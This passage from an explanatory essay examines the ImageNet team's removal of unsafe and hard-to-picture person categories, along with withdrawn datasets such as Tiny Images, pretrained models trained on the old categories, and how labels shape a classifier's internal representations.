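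The number of ratings depended on how much the workers disagreed. Once a synset had at least four ratings, the software compared the last three with the earlier ones. If all three were within one standard deviation of the earlier average, collection stopped, and the synset's score was the average of all its ratings. Otherwise, the software collected another rating. Synsets needed 8.8 ratings on average.

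The median score was 2.60. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20, "job candidate" 2.64 and "bookworm" 3.77, while "cashier" scored 4.20 and "rock star" 4.86. After reviewing the results, Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which excluded 1,081 categories and left 158. They said other researchers could choose a different threshold.

| | Categories of people | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cleanup | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
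| Removed as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Removed as hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left | 158 | 133,697 |

The imageability threshold had more effect than the table suggests. For the announcement, Yang and colleagues also had workers rate the imageability of the sensitive categories, and only 219 of the 2,394 safe or sensitive ones scored above 4. Deleting only the 438 offensive categories and then applying the same threshold would still have removed more than nine tenths of the rest. The students' decisions about sensitive terms changed the outcome for only about 60 categories that people find easy to picture.

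The team then had workers record the apparent gender, skin color and age of the people in the remaining pictures, using a random sample of 100 pictures from each of the 139 categories with at least that many. Women were underrepresented overall. On average, workers marked dark skin in 6.2% of a category's pictures, but the share was far higher in some categories, including "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%).

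Yang and colleagues decided not to publish these annotations, because a wrong entry for gender or race could distress the person in the picture. They proposed a web tool that would balance a category by leaving out pictures of the larger groups. But other researchers could not use the unpublished annotations to test whether a model makes more errors for some groups than for others.

The team originally planned to delete the unsafe categories and only flag those that were hard to picture, but it had deleted both by the time the cleaned dataset came out in early 2021. The notice from ImageNet (2021) gives the number of filtered categories as 2,702, but the two reviews excluded 1,593 and 1,081, or 2,674 in total. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) report that the dataset went from 21,841 categories to 19,167, which is also a drop of 2,674. Their image counts fell by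 1,043,587, exactly the sum of the two removals in the table. The total of 2,674 therefore seems right for the published dataset, and the notice doesn't explain the other 28.

### What the two criteria miss

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a "safe" label is only one that is not offensive in itself, and that inferring it from a photograph may still be impossible, useless or unethical. They think recognizing swimmers could be justified for safety monitoring, but that each use needs its own assessment. They also question some of the 158 categories they kept. "Bridegroom" depends on cultural assumptions about weddings, and "basketball player" might be better replaced by a label for a person interacting with a basketball.

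Imageability is a flawed substitute for what the team wanted to know, which was whether a photograph can show that someone belongs to a category. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, presumably because raters pictured someone they knew, but a photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she has siblings. Raters also gave low scores to unfamiliar words, so "cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues noticed both problems but kept the measure because psychologists had an established procedure for it. A more direct test would have been to ask people which women in a set of photographs were sisters, and the category would have failed because their answers would have been no better than chance.

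Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) found the imageability scores little help when choosing categories for *FACET*, a set of pictures built at Meta to test whether vision models work equally well for different groups of people. Many of the highest-scoring categories named a demographic group. "Black woman", for example, scored 5 out of 5, and one of the 20 control questions used "male person" as a category certain to score 5. The safety review should have removed "Black woman", because race and sex were among the students' grounds for marking a category as sensitive, but imageability alone would have kept some of the most contested categories.

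Gustafson and colleagues dropped the scores and chose 52 categories themselves, mostly occupations, sports and arts. But they started from the 1,239 synsets that the 12 students had left on the safe list, so the students' judgments also shaped another group's dataset.

Luccioni and Crawford reject the whole approach. They use the term "automated essentialism" for the assumption that people have fixed, visible attributes that show others who they are. They ask why a woman holding a child should be labeled a "mother", or a person hanging up laundry a "washerwoman". Other labels they found in the cleaned dataset, such as "stranger", describe a relation to someone outside the picture.

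The objection is convincing for family relations and anything else that depends on a person's history or how she sees herself, but it is weaker for activities. A photograph of someone skiing down a slope is good evidence that she is skiing, and a model can recognize this without inferring anything about her identity. The problem comes from WordNet's nouns, which name a kind of person rather than an activity. Labels for what people are doing, like the one Yang and colleagues suggest for basketball, would avoid much of this problem.

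The students judged words and definitions, following instructions with examples, although Luccioni and Crawford describe them as having judged images and complain that nobody defined "safe". Because the students did not judge images, offensive pictures remained under inoffensive names. The category "model" consists almost entirely of sexualized pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" has candid pictures of people asleep on trains and in bed, and "birth" includes a close-up of a woman in labor. In October 2019 the ImageNet team added to its announcement that it was also dealing with questionable photographs and blurring faces, but Luccioni and Crawford still found offensive pictures like these in the version released in 2021.

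### Pictures that stayed under other labels

Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from 1,424 of the deleted categories still in the dataset. ImageNet's builders had collected pictures separately for each category, and the same picture could end up in several. When the team deleted one of those categories, the picture stayed in the others.

This affected around 2.5% of the million or so pictures that the team removed from the person categories. For many of them, the result was harmless or even an improvement. Pictures of a "songstress" remain under "singer", which drops an old-fashioned distinction between men and women. But some pictures from "cover girl" now appear only under "G-string", and some from "lover" only under "bosom", so they have lost the labels that at least described these women as people.

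The students reviewed only categories of people, so they never reviewed "G-string" or "bosom". Yang and colleagues note that people also appear in pictures of pets, household objects and sports, but they expected fewer problems there than in the person subtree. They are probably right about most such pictures, but the exceptions can be serious. Crawford and Paglen describe a photograph, labeled "toy", of a dark-skinned toddler in torn, dirty clothes holding a doll. The cleanup did not cover that label.

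The ImageNet team left the categories in ImageNet-1k unchanged. It marked every face, found at least one in 17% of the pictures, and released a version with the faces blurred. Models trained on the blurred pictures were only slightly less accurate at recognizing objects. Blurring gives bystanders some privacy, but it does not change the label on the picture.

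## Old dataset copies, derived datasets and pretrained models

When the ImageNet team published its cleaned dataset in early 2021, the full version with all 2,832 categories of people had been public for almost ten years. The cleanup changed the files on ImageNet's website, but other people still had copies of the old ones. Some had built new datasets from ImageNet or directly from WordNet, and many had trained models on the old categories and released them.

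### Copies that stay in circulation

The 2011 version is no longer on the ImageNet website, but Luccioni and Crawford point out that several versions of ImageNet are available on sites such as Academic Torrents, where people share large research files. Anyone can still get the deleted categories as long as one of these sites has a complete copy.

The best evidence on how much such copies matter comes from two other datasets. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft dataset for face recognition, and DukeMTMC was a Duke University dataset for tracking people across several video cameras. Their creators took both offline in April 2019, after critics objected to how the pictures had been collected and how others were using them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about a fifth of the papers that cite each dataset or a derivative. Among papers published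 in 2020, it found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including derivatives. If the samples are typical, researchers used the two more than 600 times in the first full year after the withdrawal. Some may have started their work before April 2019, but Peng and colleagues treat their counts as minimums because they could not find every derived dataset.

A retraction can work by making the data unavailable or by persuading researchers to stop using it. The retractions of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did neither very well. MS-Celeb-1M remained on Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized for breaking research ethics rules, but not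 through any official channel. The official copies of both licenses also disappeared. When Microsoft took down its page, it removed the license that prohibited people from sharing the data.

Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction does little to reduce harm, but the creators of the two retracted datasets they studied never clearly asked people to stop using them. A clear request, like the one the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images made, might work better.

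### How Tiny Images used WordNet

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how many pictures a computer needs to recognize a new one by finding the most similar pictures in a collection and using their labels. They searched seven image search engines for each non-abstract noun in WordNet. Over eight months, their software collected 97 million pictures, up to 3,000 per noun. Removing duplicates and blank images left 79,302,017 pictures for 75,062 nouns. The team shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels so that the collection would fit on one hard disk.

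Torralba and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. Beyond the first hundred results for a word, about 44% of the pictures matched it. Labels under "person" were right 44% of the time, compared with 71% for animals. They considered the dataset too large to clean and used WordNet's hierarchy to reduce the effect of the errors. When deciding whether a picture showed a person, the computer could count any label beneath "person" as evidence, including a slur. This method detected people about as well as programs built specifically for that task. The offensive categories did not visibly harm the results, which may be one reason they stayed in the dataset for so long.

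ImageNet's builders had at least left out synsets whose definitions contained a warning, but the Tiny Images team describes no such rule. In 2020, Prabhu and Birhane found racial and sexual slurs among the Tiny Images categories and published counts and sample pictures. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, one slur for Black people had nearly 2,000 pictures, and other labels included "child molester" and "rape suspect". The dataset also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

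Torralba and colleagues took the dataset offline after The Register, a technology news site, alerted MIT to the findings. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they apologized, promised not to put the dataset back online, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. They explained that people can have trouble recognizing the content of such small images, and that inspecting all 80 million by hand, "even if feasible, will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed."

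This is a good reason not to promise a clean set of pictures, but it doesn't apply to the labels. Twelve graduate students had reviewed ImageNet's categories of people by reading names and definitions. With WordNet's hierarchy, the Tiny Images team could have deleted everything under "person" in one step. That would have removed the slurs for people, but pictures of people would have remained in other categories. A photograph taken up a woman's skirt, for example, might well be under "skirt". Prabhu and Birhane quote the team's estimate that 23% of the pictures, or about 18 million, had people in them. Cleaning could have fixed most of the labels, but nobody had asked the people in the pictures for consent, and only withdrawing the dataset dealt with that.

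Copies of the dataset remained available after its withdrawal. A listing on Academic Torrents, *Tiny Images Dataset*, still offers the complete set, including all its nouns, with no notice of the withdrawal. The site's field for marking a dataset as superseded is blank. The listing recorded only one download in ten days, so demand for the full set is probably small. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) also credits the audit with inspiring PASS, a new dataset with no pictures of people.

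### Datasets derived from Tiny Images and WordNet

Far more researchers know Tiny Images through two small datasets that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made from it. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures in ten categories, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 has 600 pictures in each of 100 categories, including "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". Krizhevsky still offers both for download in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* and names Tiny Images as their source, but he does not mention that its creators withdrew it. The creators did not mention the CIFAR datasets in the statement that The Next Web reprinted, so users had to decide whether the request to delete copies applied to CIFAR.

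The slurs in Tiny Images make little difference to CIFAR-10, which has no categories of people and never used the slurs as labels. But the makers of CIFAR-100 paid students to look through all the pictures found by searching for a category's name or the narrower terms beneath it in WordNet, and to throw out those that didn't match the category. The narrower terms beneath "woman" include several insults, so some of the 600 pictures now labeled "woman" may have been collected for Tiny Images by searching for an insult.

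If so, the students in effect relabeled these pictures. A model trained on CIFAR-100 can't learn the insult as a separate category, since all 600 pictures have the same label. But the original search could still affect what the model learns about women, for example if searching for insults returned more sexualized pictures. Researchers with a full copy of Tiny Images could check this by looking up the original search terms, using a file on Krizhevsky's page that matches CIFAR-100 pictures to their positions in Tiny Images. This would be impossible if everyone had deleted their copies, as Torralba and colleagues asked.

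Tencent ML-Images, a dataset of 18 million pictures in about 11,000 categories, also took categories from WordNet. In July 2020, ten months after the ImageNet team announced its cleanup, Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent's dataset still had at least 315 of the 1,593 categories the team had marked as unsafe. They describe the 1,593 as hard to picture, but the team removed a different set for that reason. The 315 include "bad person" and "mamma's boy", but also "orphan". The overlap shows that correcting one dataset leaves the same categories in others unless their own curators act. It doesn't show how many insults Tencent kept, because most of the 1,593 are ordinary words.

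People who make derived datasets can also add judgments that the original creators never made. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older set of face photographs. Seven of them added new labels to the pictures. Four labeled gender, three labeled race or ethnicity, and two labeled other attributes such as "attractiveness".

### Models trained on the old categories

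A developer who starts from a pretrained model doesn't need to download ImageNet, only the model's weights, which are the numbers that someone else's training run produced. Luccioni and Crawford checked which version of the full ImageNet was used for 65 models in timm, a large library of pretrained vision models.

| Version of the full ImageNet | Categories | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Official version of 2011 | 21,841 | 24 |
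| Google's version | 21,843 | 32 |
| Microsoft's version | 21,841 | 6 |
| Reduced version (ImageNet-21K-P) | 11,221 | 2 |
| Cleaned official version of 2021 | 19,167 | 1 |

Google's version is the 2011 dataset with two more categories, "picture" and "bleacher". Microsoft's has the categories in a different order. Both include the categories of people that the ImageNet team later deleted, so 62 of the 65 models were trained on them. The reduced version leaves out categories with fewer than 500 pictures, to make training more efficient. This rule didn't take offensiveness into account, so an offensive category with at least 500 pictures would have stayed.

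Many of these models are older than the cleaned dataset, so their developers could not have used it. But Luccioni and Crawford count 20 models trained after its release, and only one of them, MViTv2, used it. The true number of later models may be higher, because some of the audit's dates probably refer to a model's design rather than its training. The audit lists two models under 2019 and 2020 that were trained on the cleaned dataset, which came out in 2021.

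The counts date from 2023 and cover only published models. Newer models may differ, and Luccioni and Crawford stress that they cannot know how many commercial systems have used ImageNet. Still, the cleaned version had not become widely used among the researchers who could most easily have switched.

Researchers probably keep using old datasets partly to make their results comparable. A researcher who wants to show that a new design beats an old one should train both on the same pictures, because otherwise the difference might come from the data. If the old model used the 2011 dataset, she has a good reason to use it too, and so does anyone who later compares a model with hers. In practice the comparisons are less exact, because companies have used their own versions of the data.

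In a model trained on Google's version, the final stage, or output layer, still has weights and a constant for each of the 21,843 categories, including the deleted ones. If the representation has 768 numbers, a common size, the layer contains

$$21{,}843 \times (768 + 1) \approx 16.8 \text{ million}$$

numbers, of which about 2.2 million belong to the 2,832 categories of people. Given a photograph of a stranger, the model computes a score for every one of these categories, including "failure", "orphan" and the sexual slurs that ImageNet's first filter missed.

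A user deleting unwanted categories needs a list that shows which score belongs to which category in her model. Microsoft changed the order of the categories, so the numbers that identify the deleted categories in the official 2011 version would point to other categories in Microsoft's models.

Many developers replace the output layer with one for their own categories, or download a model already fine-tuned on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k. Either way, they keep the rest of the network. About 7% of the pictures in the 2011 dataset belonged to categories of people that the ImageNet team has since removed, and the original training adjusted the network to recognize those categories. Discarding the output layer doesn't undo those adjustments, although only experiments can show how much of the distinction between the categories remains.

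Dataset licenses do little to control how trained weights are distributed. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, but Peng and colleagues found nine code repositories that offered models trained on ImageNet under commercial licenses, and the widely used libraries Keras and PyTorch include such models. When users asked online whether this was allowed, a PyTorch representative replied that the weights may be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but that there was no official answer. A Keras representative wrote that weights generally have their own license. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and take no position on the law. If the Keras representative is right, though, dataset creators who tighten their terms or withdraw their data gain no control over existing models.

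### Version numbers and deprecation notices

Researchers can easily miss a correction because most datasets have no fixed place to check for one. Peng and colleagues examined 38 related datasets and found that none was in a shared repository or had a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a dataset's record even if its website moves. In 42 of 446 citations, they could not tell which dataset the researchers had used.

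*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) recommends that creators revise datasets as problems come up and document what they removed and why. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends a new version number for every change to the files and a deprecation report at the dataset's DOI, which tells users that they should no longer use the data. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes a framework in which creators also publish a timeline, allow appeals, and set rules for who can access the data later.

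Version numbers would remove some of the confusion around ImageNet. "ImageNet-21k" can mean the 2011 dataset, the cleaned one or a company's variant, so a developer who reads only that name can't tell whether a model was trained on the deleted categories. But version numbers would not necessarily change which data people use. Researchers went on training with the old dataset after the ImageNet team offered a cleaned version on its official website. Some may not have known about the change, but others probably kept the old data for practical reasons that version numbers wouldn't affect.

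Deprecation notices should work best on researchers who would stop using a dataset if asked. Someone has to post the notice where those researchers will see it, and the empty field on Academic Torrents shows how easily this can fail. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organizations deprecate datasets themselves and keep public lists of them. This would help when the creators have moved on or don't want to draw attention to a mistake. It also calls for extra transparency, because outside groups may have their own motives.

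Conferences have more leverage because researchers want to publish. Peng and colleagues recommend that program committees require authors to check whether a dataset has been retracted, as others have proposed for citations of retracted papers. Such a rule might have prevented many of the 2020 papers that used MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, if it had also covered derived datasets. It would not affect companies that don't publish. Dataset creators also told Peng and colleagues that their work already earns little recognition and that long-term upkeep would make it less attractive. Peng and colleagues accept that this is a real drawback and want creators, conferences and users to share the work.

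A good deprecation process would also keep an archive, which would address Crawford and Paglen's worry about datasets that disappear. Controlled access to the archive would let an auditor trace CIFAR-100's pictures to their original search terms without making 79 million pictures public.

Notices and version numbers do not change a model that has already been trained. Peng and colleagues advise creators to state in the license whether its restrictions also apply to models trained on the data, which may help with future datasets. For existing models, the most useful notice would name the exact dataset version on the model's own page, so that developers could at least choose a model trained on the cleaned data, as would have been possible with the models in the timm audit.

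## How labels shape a classifier's internal representation

After a developer discards a pretrained model's output layer, the old labels' remaining influence on the model depends on how training used them. This is easiest to see in a small calculation.

### How one training step moves a photograph

The quantity that training reduces, $-\log p_y$, is called the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the scores $s_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$, it is

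$$L = -s_y + \log \sum_c e^{s_c}.$$

If the score of category $c$ rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate $p_c - y_c$, where $p_c$ is the category's probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the assigned category and 0 for all the others. The score depends on the representation through $w_c$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h(x)} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c.$$

Training moves $h(x)$ against this sum, toward the assigned category's weights and away from the others.

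Suppose a classifier has three categories, "failure", "child" and "skier", and a representation of only two numbers. The categories' weights are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the constants are zero. The network represents one photograph of a child as $(1, 0)$ and a photograph of another child as $(0, 1)$. The first photograph's scores are 1, 0 and −1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If its label is "failure", the sum is

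$$-0.335\,(1, 0) + 0.245\,(0, 1) + 0.090\,(-1, -1) = (-0.425,\ 0.155),$$

and a step of size 1 in the opposite direction takes the photograph to $(1.425, -0.155)$. The same calculation for the second photograph gives a different result for each label it might have.

| | First photograph | Second photograph | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Both labeled "failure" | (1.42, −0.15) | (0.85, 0.42) | 0.82 |
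| First "failure", second "child" | (1.42, −0.15) | (−0.15, 1.42) | 2.23 |

The last two rows differ only in the second photograph's label. With the weights fixed, small enough steps cannot move two pictures with the same label farther apart, because the loss is a convex function of the representation. If the labels differ, each step also adds the step size times the difference between the two categories' weights to the gap.

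Training a classifier does not use the category names. ImageNet-1k's "tiger cat" category, for example, is supposed to contain striped house cats, but Kisel and colleagues found many tigers in it. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the category's training pictures as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Training moves the classifier's representations of these tigers toward those of house cats and away from those of the tigers in the "tiger" category.

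A network uses the same weights for every picture, so a training update that moves one picture's internal representation tends to move those of similar-looking pictures too. If two similar-looking pictures have different labels, the network has to use some visible difference between them or memorize which is which. The final arrangement of representations therefore depends on both the labels and the pictures' appearance.

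### What an insult costs in training

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the classifier gives to the labeled category. Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a husky a probability of 0.6 for the correct label, "Siberian husky", and 0.4 for "malamute". The loss is $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51. If it gives a photo labeled "child" a probability of 0.6 for "child" and 0.4 for "failure", the loss is the same. Training lowers the score for "failure" as strongly as it lowers the score for "malamute".

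Training also penalizes answers that people would accept, as heavily as it penalizes insulting ones. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed crowd workers the pictures that ResNet-101, a standard network of the time, had misclassified, and asked whether its answer was relevant. When they counted an answer as right if at least four of five workers accepted it, the error rate fell from 22.7% to 9.5%. Many of these pictures contained several objects, and the network had named one that the label left out.

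Developers can penalize some errors more than others during training. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) gave AlexNet, an early image classifier, temporary outputs that sorted pictures into broad groups, and added a penalty for choosing the wrong group. The share of pictures whose correct label was missing from the network's top five answers fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. This approach discourages a network from confusing a child with a teapot, but it would do little to stop the network from calling a child a failure, because "child" and "failure" both come under "person".

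Penalizing insulting errors more heavily would require somebody to decide how bad each error is, which is another value judgment. The heavier penalty also wouldn't help with the child whose photograph ImageNet's builders put under "failure", because training treats that label as correct and penalizes the network for answering "child".

### Neural collapse and the flat list

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost all its training pictures correctly. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven datasets, including a version of ImageNet with 600 pictures per category. As training went on, the network's internal representations of the pictures in each category gathered more tightly around their average. The category averages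 became equally far from their shared center and from one another. The final layer's weights lined up with these averages, and the classifier in effect chose the category with the nearest average. They called this neural collapse.

With $C$ categories, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, seen from the center, approaches

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

For three categories this is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. For 1,000 categories it is about −0.001, which is almost a right angle.

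ImageNet classifiers normally train on a flat list of categories, without the links between them. If neural collapse were complete, "husky" would be as far from "malamute" as from "teapot" in the classifier's internal representation, and "failure" would be as far from "child" as from "sunglasses". Papyan and colleagues write that there would be "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes than any other two". The representation would not reflect the editors' decisions about which categories belong together.

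Decisions about how finely to divide the world into categories would have a large effect, though. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (Wang and Cottrell, 2015) reduced ImageNet-1k's 1,000 categories to 308 everyday ones, merging 118 kinds of dog into the single category "dog". Under complete collapse, a network trained on the original list would represent dogs as 118 evenly spaced points, while a network trained on the shorter list would represent them as one point, even if the dog photographs were the same.

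The even spacing reflects the way programmers write down labels. Training software usually represents a label as a list with a 1 in the assigned category's position and 0 everywhere else, so any two labels are equally different. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analyze a simplified model in which training can move each picture's representation freely to reduce a squared-error loss. They prove that pictures with the same label end up at a single point, whatever numbers stand for the labels. But the spacing between the points depends on those numbers. They conjecture that, when every category has the same number of pictures, the points are evenly spaced only if the labels are. If so, a programmer who wrote similar codes for related categories would get unevenly spaced points from the same pictures.

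Complete collapse is an idealization, and for the full ImageNet it is impossible. A representation of 768 numbers can hold at most 769 points that are all equally far from each other, and the 2011 dataset had 21,841 categories, with very different numbers of pictures. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes collapse as well documented but notes that standard training does not enforce it in practice. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that new pictures don't collapse the way training pictures do. In several of their experiments, networks with more collapse on the training pictures did worse on new pictures and when reused for other tasks.

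Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested the effect of labels that mean nothing at all. They randomly split each of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 in two, so that half the cats had one label and the other half another, and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the pictures formed ten groups that matched the original categories. Later they separated into 20, although nothing visible distinguished one half of the cats from the other. The original ten groups remained visible in the distances even at the end of training, since the two halves of a category stayed closer to each other than to other categories. (When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged categories instead, traces of the originals also survived in some types of network.)

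An arbitrary label can push similar photographs apart in a network's internal representation, but the separation can't carry over to new photographs, because no rule can predict a random split. If the photographs labeled "failure" had nothing in common, the network could only memorize them, and the label would have little systematic effect on how it classifies photographs of new people. The label has more effect if the photographs share a feature that the network can recognize in new ones.

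### Similarities the network finds in the pictures

Networks group related categories even when they are trained on a flat list of labels that doesn't specify which ones are related. In 2017, Alsallakh and colleagues counted how often several publicly available ImageNet-1k classifiers confused each pair of categories, and arranged the counts in a table with similar categories next to each other. More than 98% of the errors were confusions within one of two groups, natural objects such as animals and plants or artifacts such as vehicles and devices. The groups are roughly equal in size, so random errors would have crossed between them about half the time. The same grouping appeared when they arranged the categories by WordNet's hierarchy, which the classifiers had never used in training.

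AlexNet learned to separate broad groups of pictures before narrower ones. After one pass through the training pictures, it already separated natural objects from artifacts fairly well, and smaller groups emerged during the second pass. Even after full training, it often confused one breed of dog with another. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu saw a similar order in CIFAR-10, where the effect of the pictures' appearance showed up before the effect of the labels.

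Shape, pose and background account for much of this grouping. Alsallakh and colleagues found, for example, that background helped identify fish and geological formations. Some units that responded to the pose of wheeled vehicles also responded to mammals, presumably because a car and a horse have similar outlines when seen from the side. WordNet has no link between horses and cars that would explain this.

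More recent classifiers also depart from the even spacing of complete collapse. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) compared the final weights $w_c$ of ten ImageNet classifiers and found that related categories had similar weights. The nearest neighbors of "hen" were other birds, those of "holster" were weapons, and those of "coral reef" were sea creatures. The same broad groups appeared across network designs, although the exact order of the neighbors varied.

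A network can learn such groups without any category labels. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabeled pictures. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that makes a representation easier to interpret by rewriting it as a combination of a few features from a large set. It found that DINOv2 implicitly encodes the ImageNet hierarchy, and that the information about this hierarchy increases from layer to layer. So if a classifier groups birds together, the labels aren't necessarily the cause.

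### How closely the learned groups follow WordNet

A model's arrangement of categories can reflect some of WordNet's hierarchy without matching it. Bersch and colleagues tested the match indirectly. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, pasted them into scenes from which they had erased the original object, and tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 composites. When they measured how unrelated the object and scene were by the distance between the categories' learned weights, accuracy fell steadily with distance, by an average of 14.5 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant. When they instead counted the links between the categories in WordNet, accuracy first fell with distance and then rose again. Categories that are far apart in WordNet are therefore not necessarily far apart in the way that affects the models' errors.

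The experiment also shows that labels have an effect even when the underlying representation was learned without them. Bersch and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to train a linear classifier on DINOv2's frozen representation. Distances between this classifier's weights reproduced the steady fall in accuracy. When they compared the pictures' DINOv2 representations directly, without weights learned from labels, they got a U-shaped curve instead. One plausible reason is that a classifier's weights describe what separates each category from the others, and the label scheme determines what the other categories are.

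Language models show a similar partial match. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) started with word2vec, an older method that represents a word by the words that appear near it. The directions with the most variation in these representations separated WordNet's broad branches, and directions with less variation separated narrower ones. The paper found the same pattern in large language models and attributes it to which words people use together. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compared a version of the Qwen2.5 language model with one that was also trained on pictures. Much the same pairs of words were similar in both models. According to the study, WordNet has fewer close pairs and a clearer hierarchy than either model.

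Researchers can also introduce WordNet when they describe what a model has learned. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) extracts a tree of categories from models that match pictures to words. The method takes its concepts from WordNet because WordNet's terms worked better in preliminary tests than descriptions written by a language model. So the concept names in the tree come from WordNet, even if the groups come from the model.

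Most of this evidence concerns animals, plants and objects, which often look alike when WordNet links them. Huskies and malamutes are close in WordNet because both are dogs, which is also why they look alike. But "failure" and "amputee" are close because an editor considered both kinds of people unfortunate, and photographs of the two need not look alike. A classifier trained on a flat list of labels has no obvious way to learn this link. The editors' judgment could still affect the classifier indirectly, since ImageNet's builders added related words to their searches. Labeling a particular photograph "failure" affects the classifier much more directly, because every training step that uses the photograph also uses that label.

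### Learning a category that nobody can see

In their 2019 audit of ImageNet's categories of people, Yang and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn categories that are hard to picture. They used 143 of the 1,239 categories their students had marked as safe, each with at least 1,000 pictures and no narrower categories beneath it. They trained a standard network, ResNet-34, from scratch on 700 pictures from each category and tested it on another 200 from each.

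The network was right 55.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 63.8% on the imageable categories, which had scored at least 4 out of 5, and 53.0% on the rest. The correlation between a category's imageability and the network's accuracy was 0.23, which is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0048$), but imageability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The averages imply that roughly 105 of the 143 categories were below the threshold, so the network did well on many categories that people find hard to picture.

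| Category | Imageability (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Black belt" | 4.4 | 92% |
| "Ancient" | 2.5 | 89% |
| "Bridegroom" | 5.0 | 40% |
| "Conversational partner" | 1.8 | 20.5% |

As one would expect, the network did well on "black belt" and badly on "conversational partner", since martial artists in uniform look alike while pictures of people talking have little else in common. It did badly on "bridegroom" mainly because WordNet has two synsets for the word, one for a man at his own wedding and one for a man who has recently married. Training pushed the network to represent the two sets of wedding photographs differently, and it often put a picture in the wrong set. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the label scheme, though the low accuracy alone could suggest that bridegrooms are hard to recognize.

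"Ancient" is the most revealing case. Most of its pictures show artifacts instead of people, and the network could easily tell them from pictures of living people by their colors and unusual objects. Its 89% accuracy here means that it had learned what an image search for "ancient" returns and nothing about the people the definition describes.

A network can also learn a stereotype, less obviously, from a category that does contain the right people. ImageNet's pictures of beekeepers mostly show people with bees, although beekeepers spend much of their lives away from them. A network trained on these pictures can score well by looking for bees. This is fairly harmless for beekeepers, but for a category such as "failure" the network might learn to look for worn clothes or a tired face. It could then apply that stereotype to anyone with those features, even though failure itself isn't visible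 in a picture.

Yang and colleagues did not test any offensive or sensitive categories, so the experiment doesn't show how well a network would learn "failure". The training and test pictures also came from the same searches. A high score shows that the network can reproduce ImageNet's labels, which it could do partly by recognizing a style of photograph that one search engine favored. To test whether a network can recognize vegetarians, for instance, researchers would need pictures, taken in similar settings, of people whose diets they had checked independently.

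Current models rely on an object's surroundings too. Bersch and colleagues tested six models on scenes with the labeled object entirely removed. The models still predicted the missing object's category 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the right one. Much of this is sensible, since fish are usually found in water, but it means that a classifier can apply a label to a picture that doesn't contain the thing the label names. A person's surroundings could affect their label in the same way.

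### Race and the category "basketball"

A stereotype can also enter a model through a category that isn't about people. Stock and Cisse counted who appears in the training pictures for "basketball", an object category in ImageNet-1k. About 55% showed at least one white person and 53% at least one Black person, so the category was fairly balanced.

To find the pictures that best fit what ResNet-101 had learned, they then altered each one in tiny steps designed to change the network's prediction. They called a picture a prototype if the network still classified it as "basketball" after ten steps, and a criticism if the prediction changed after one.

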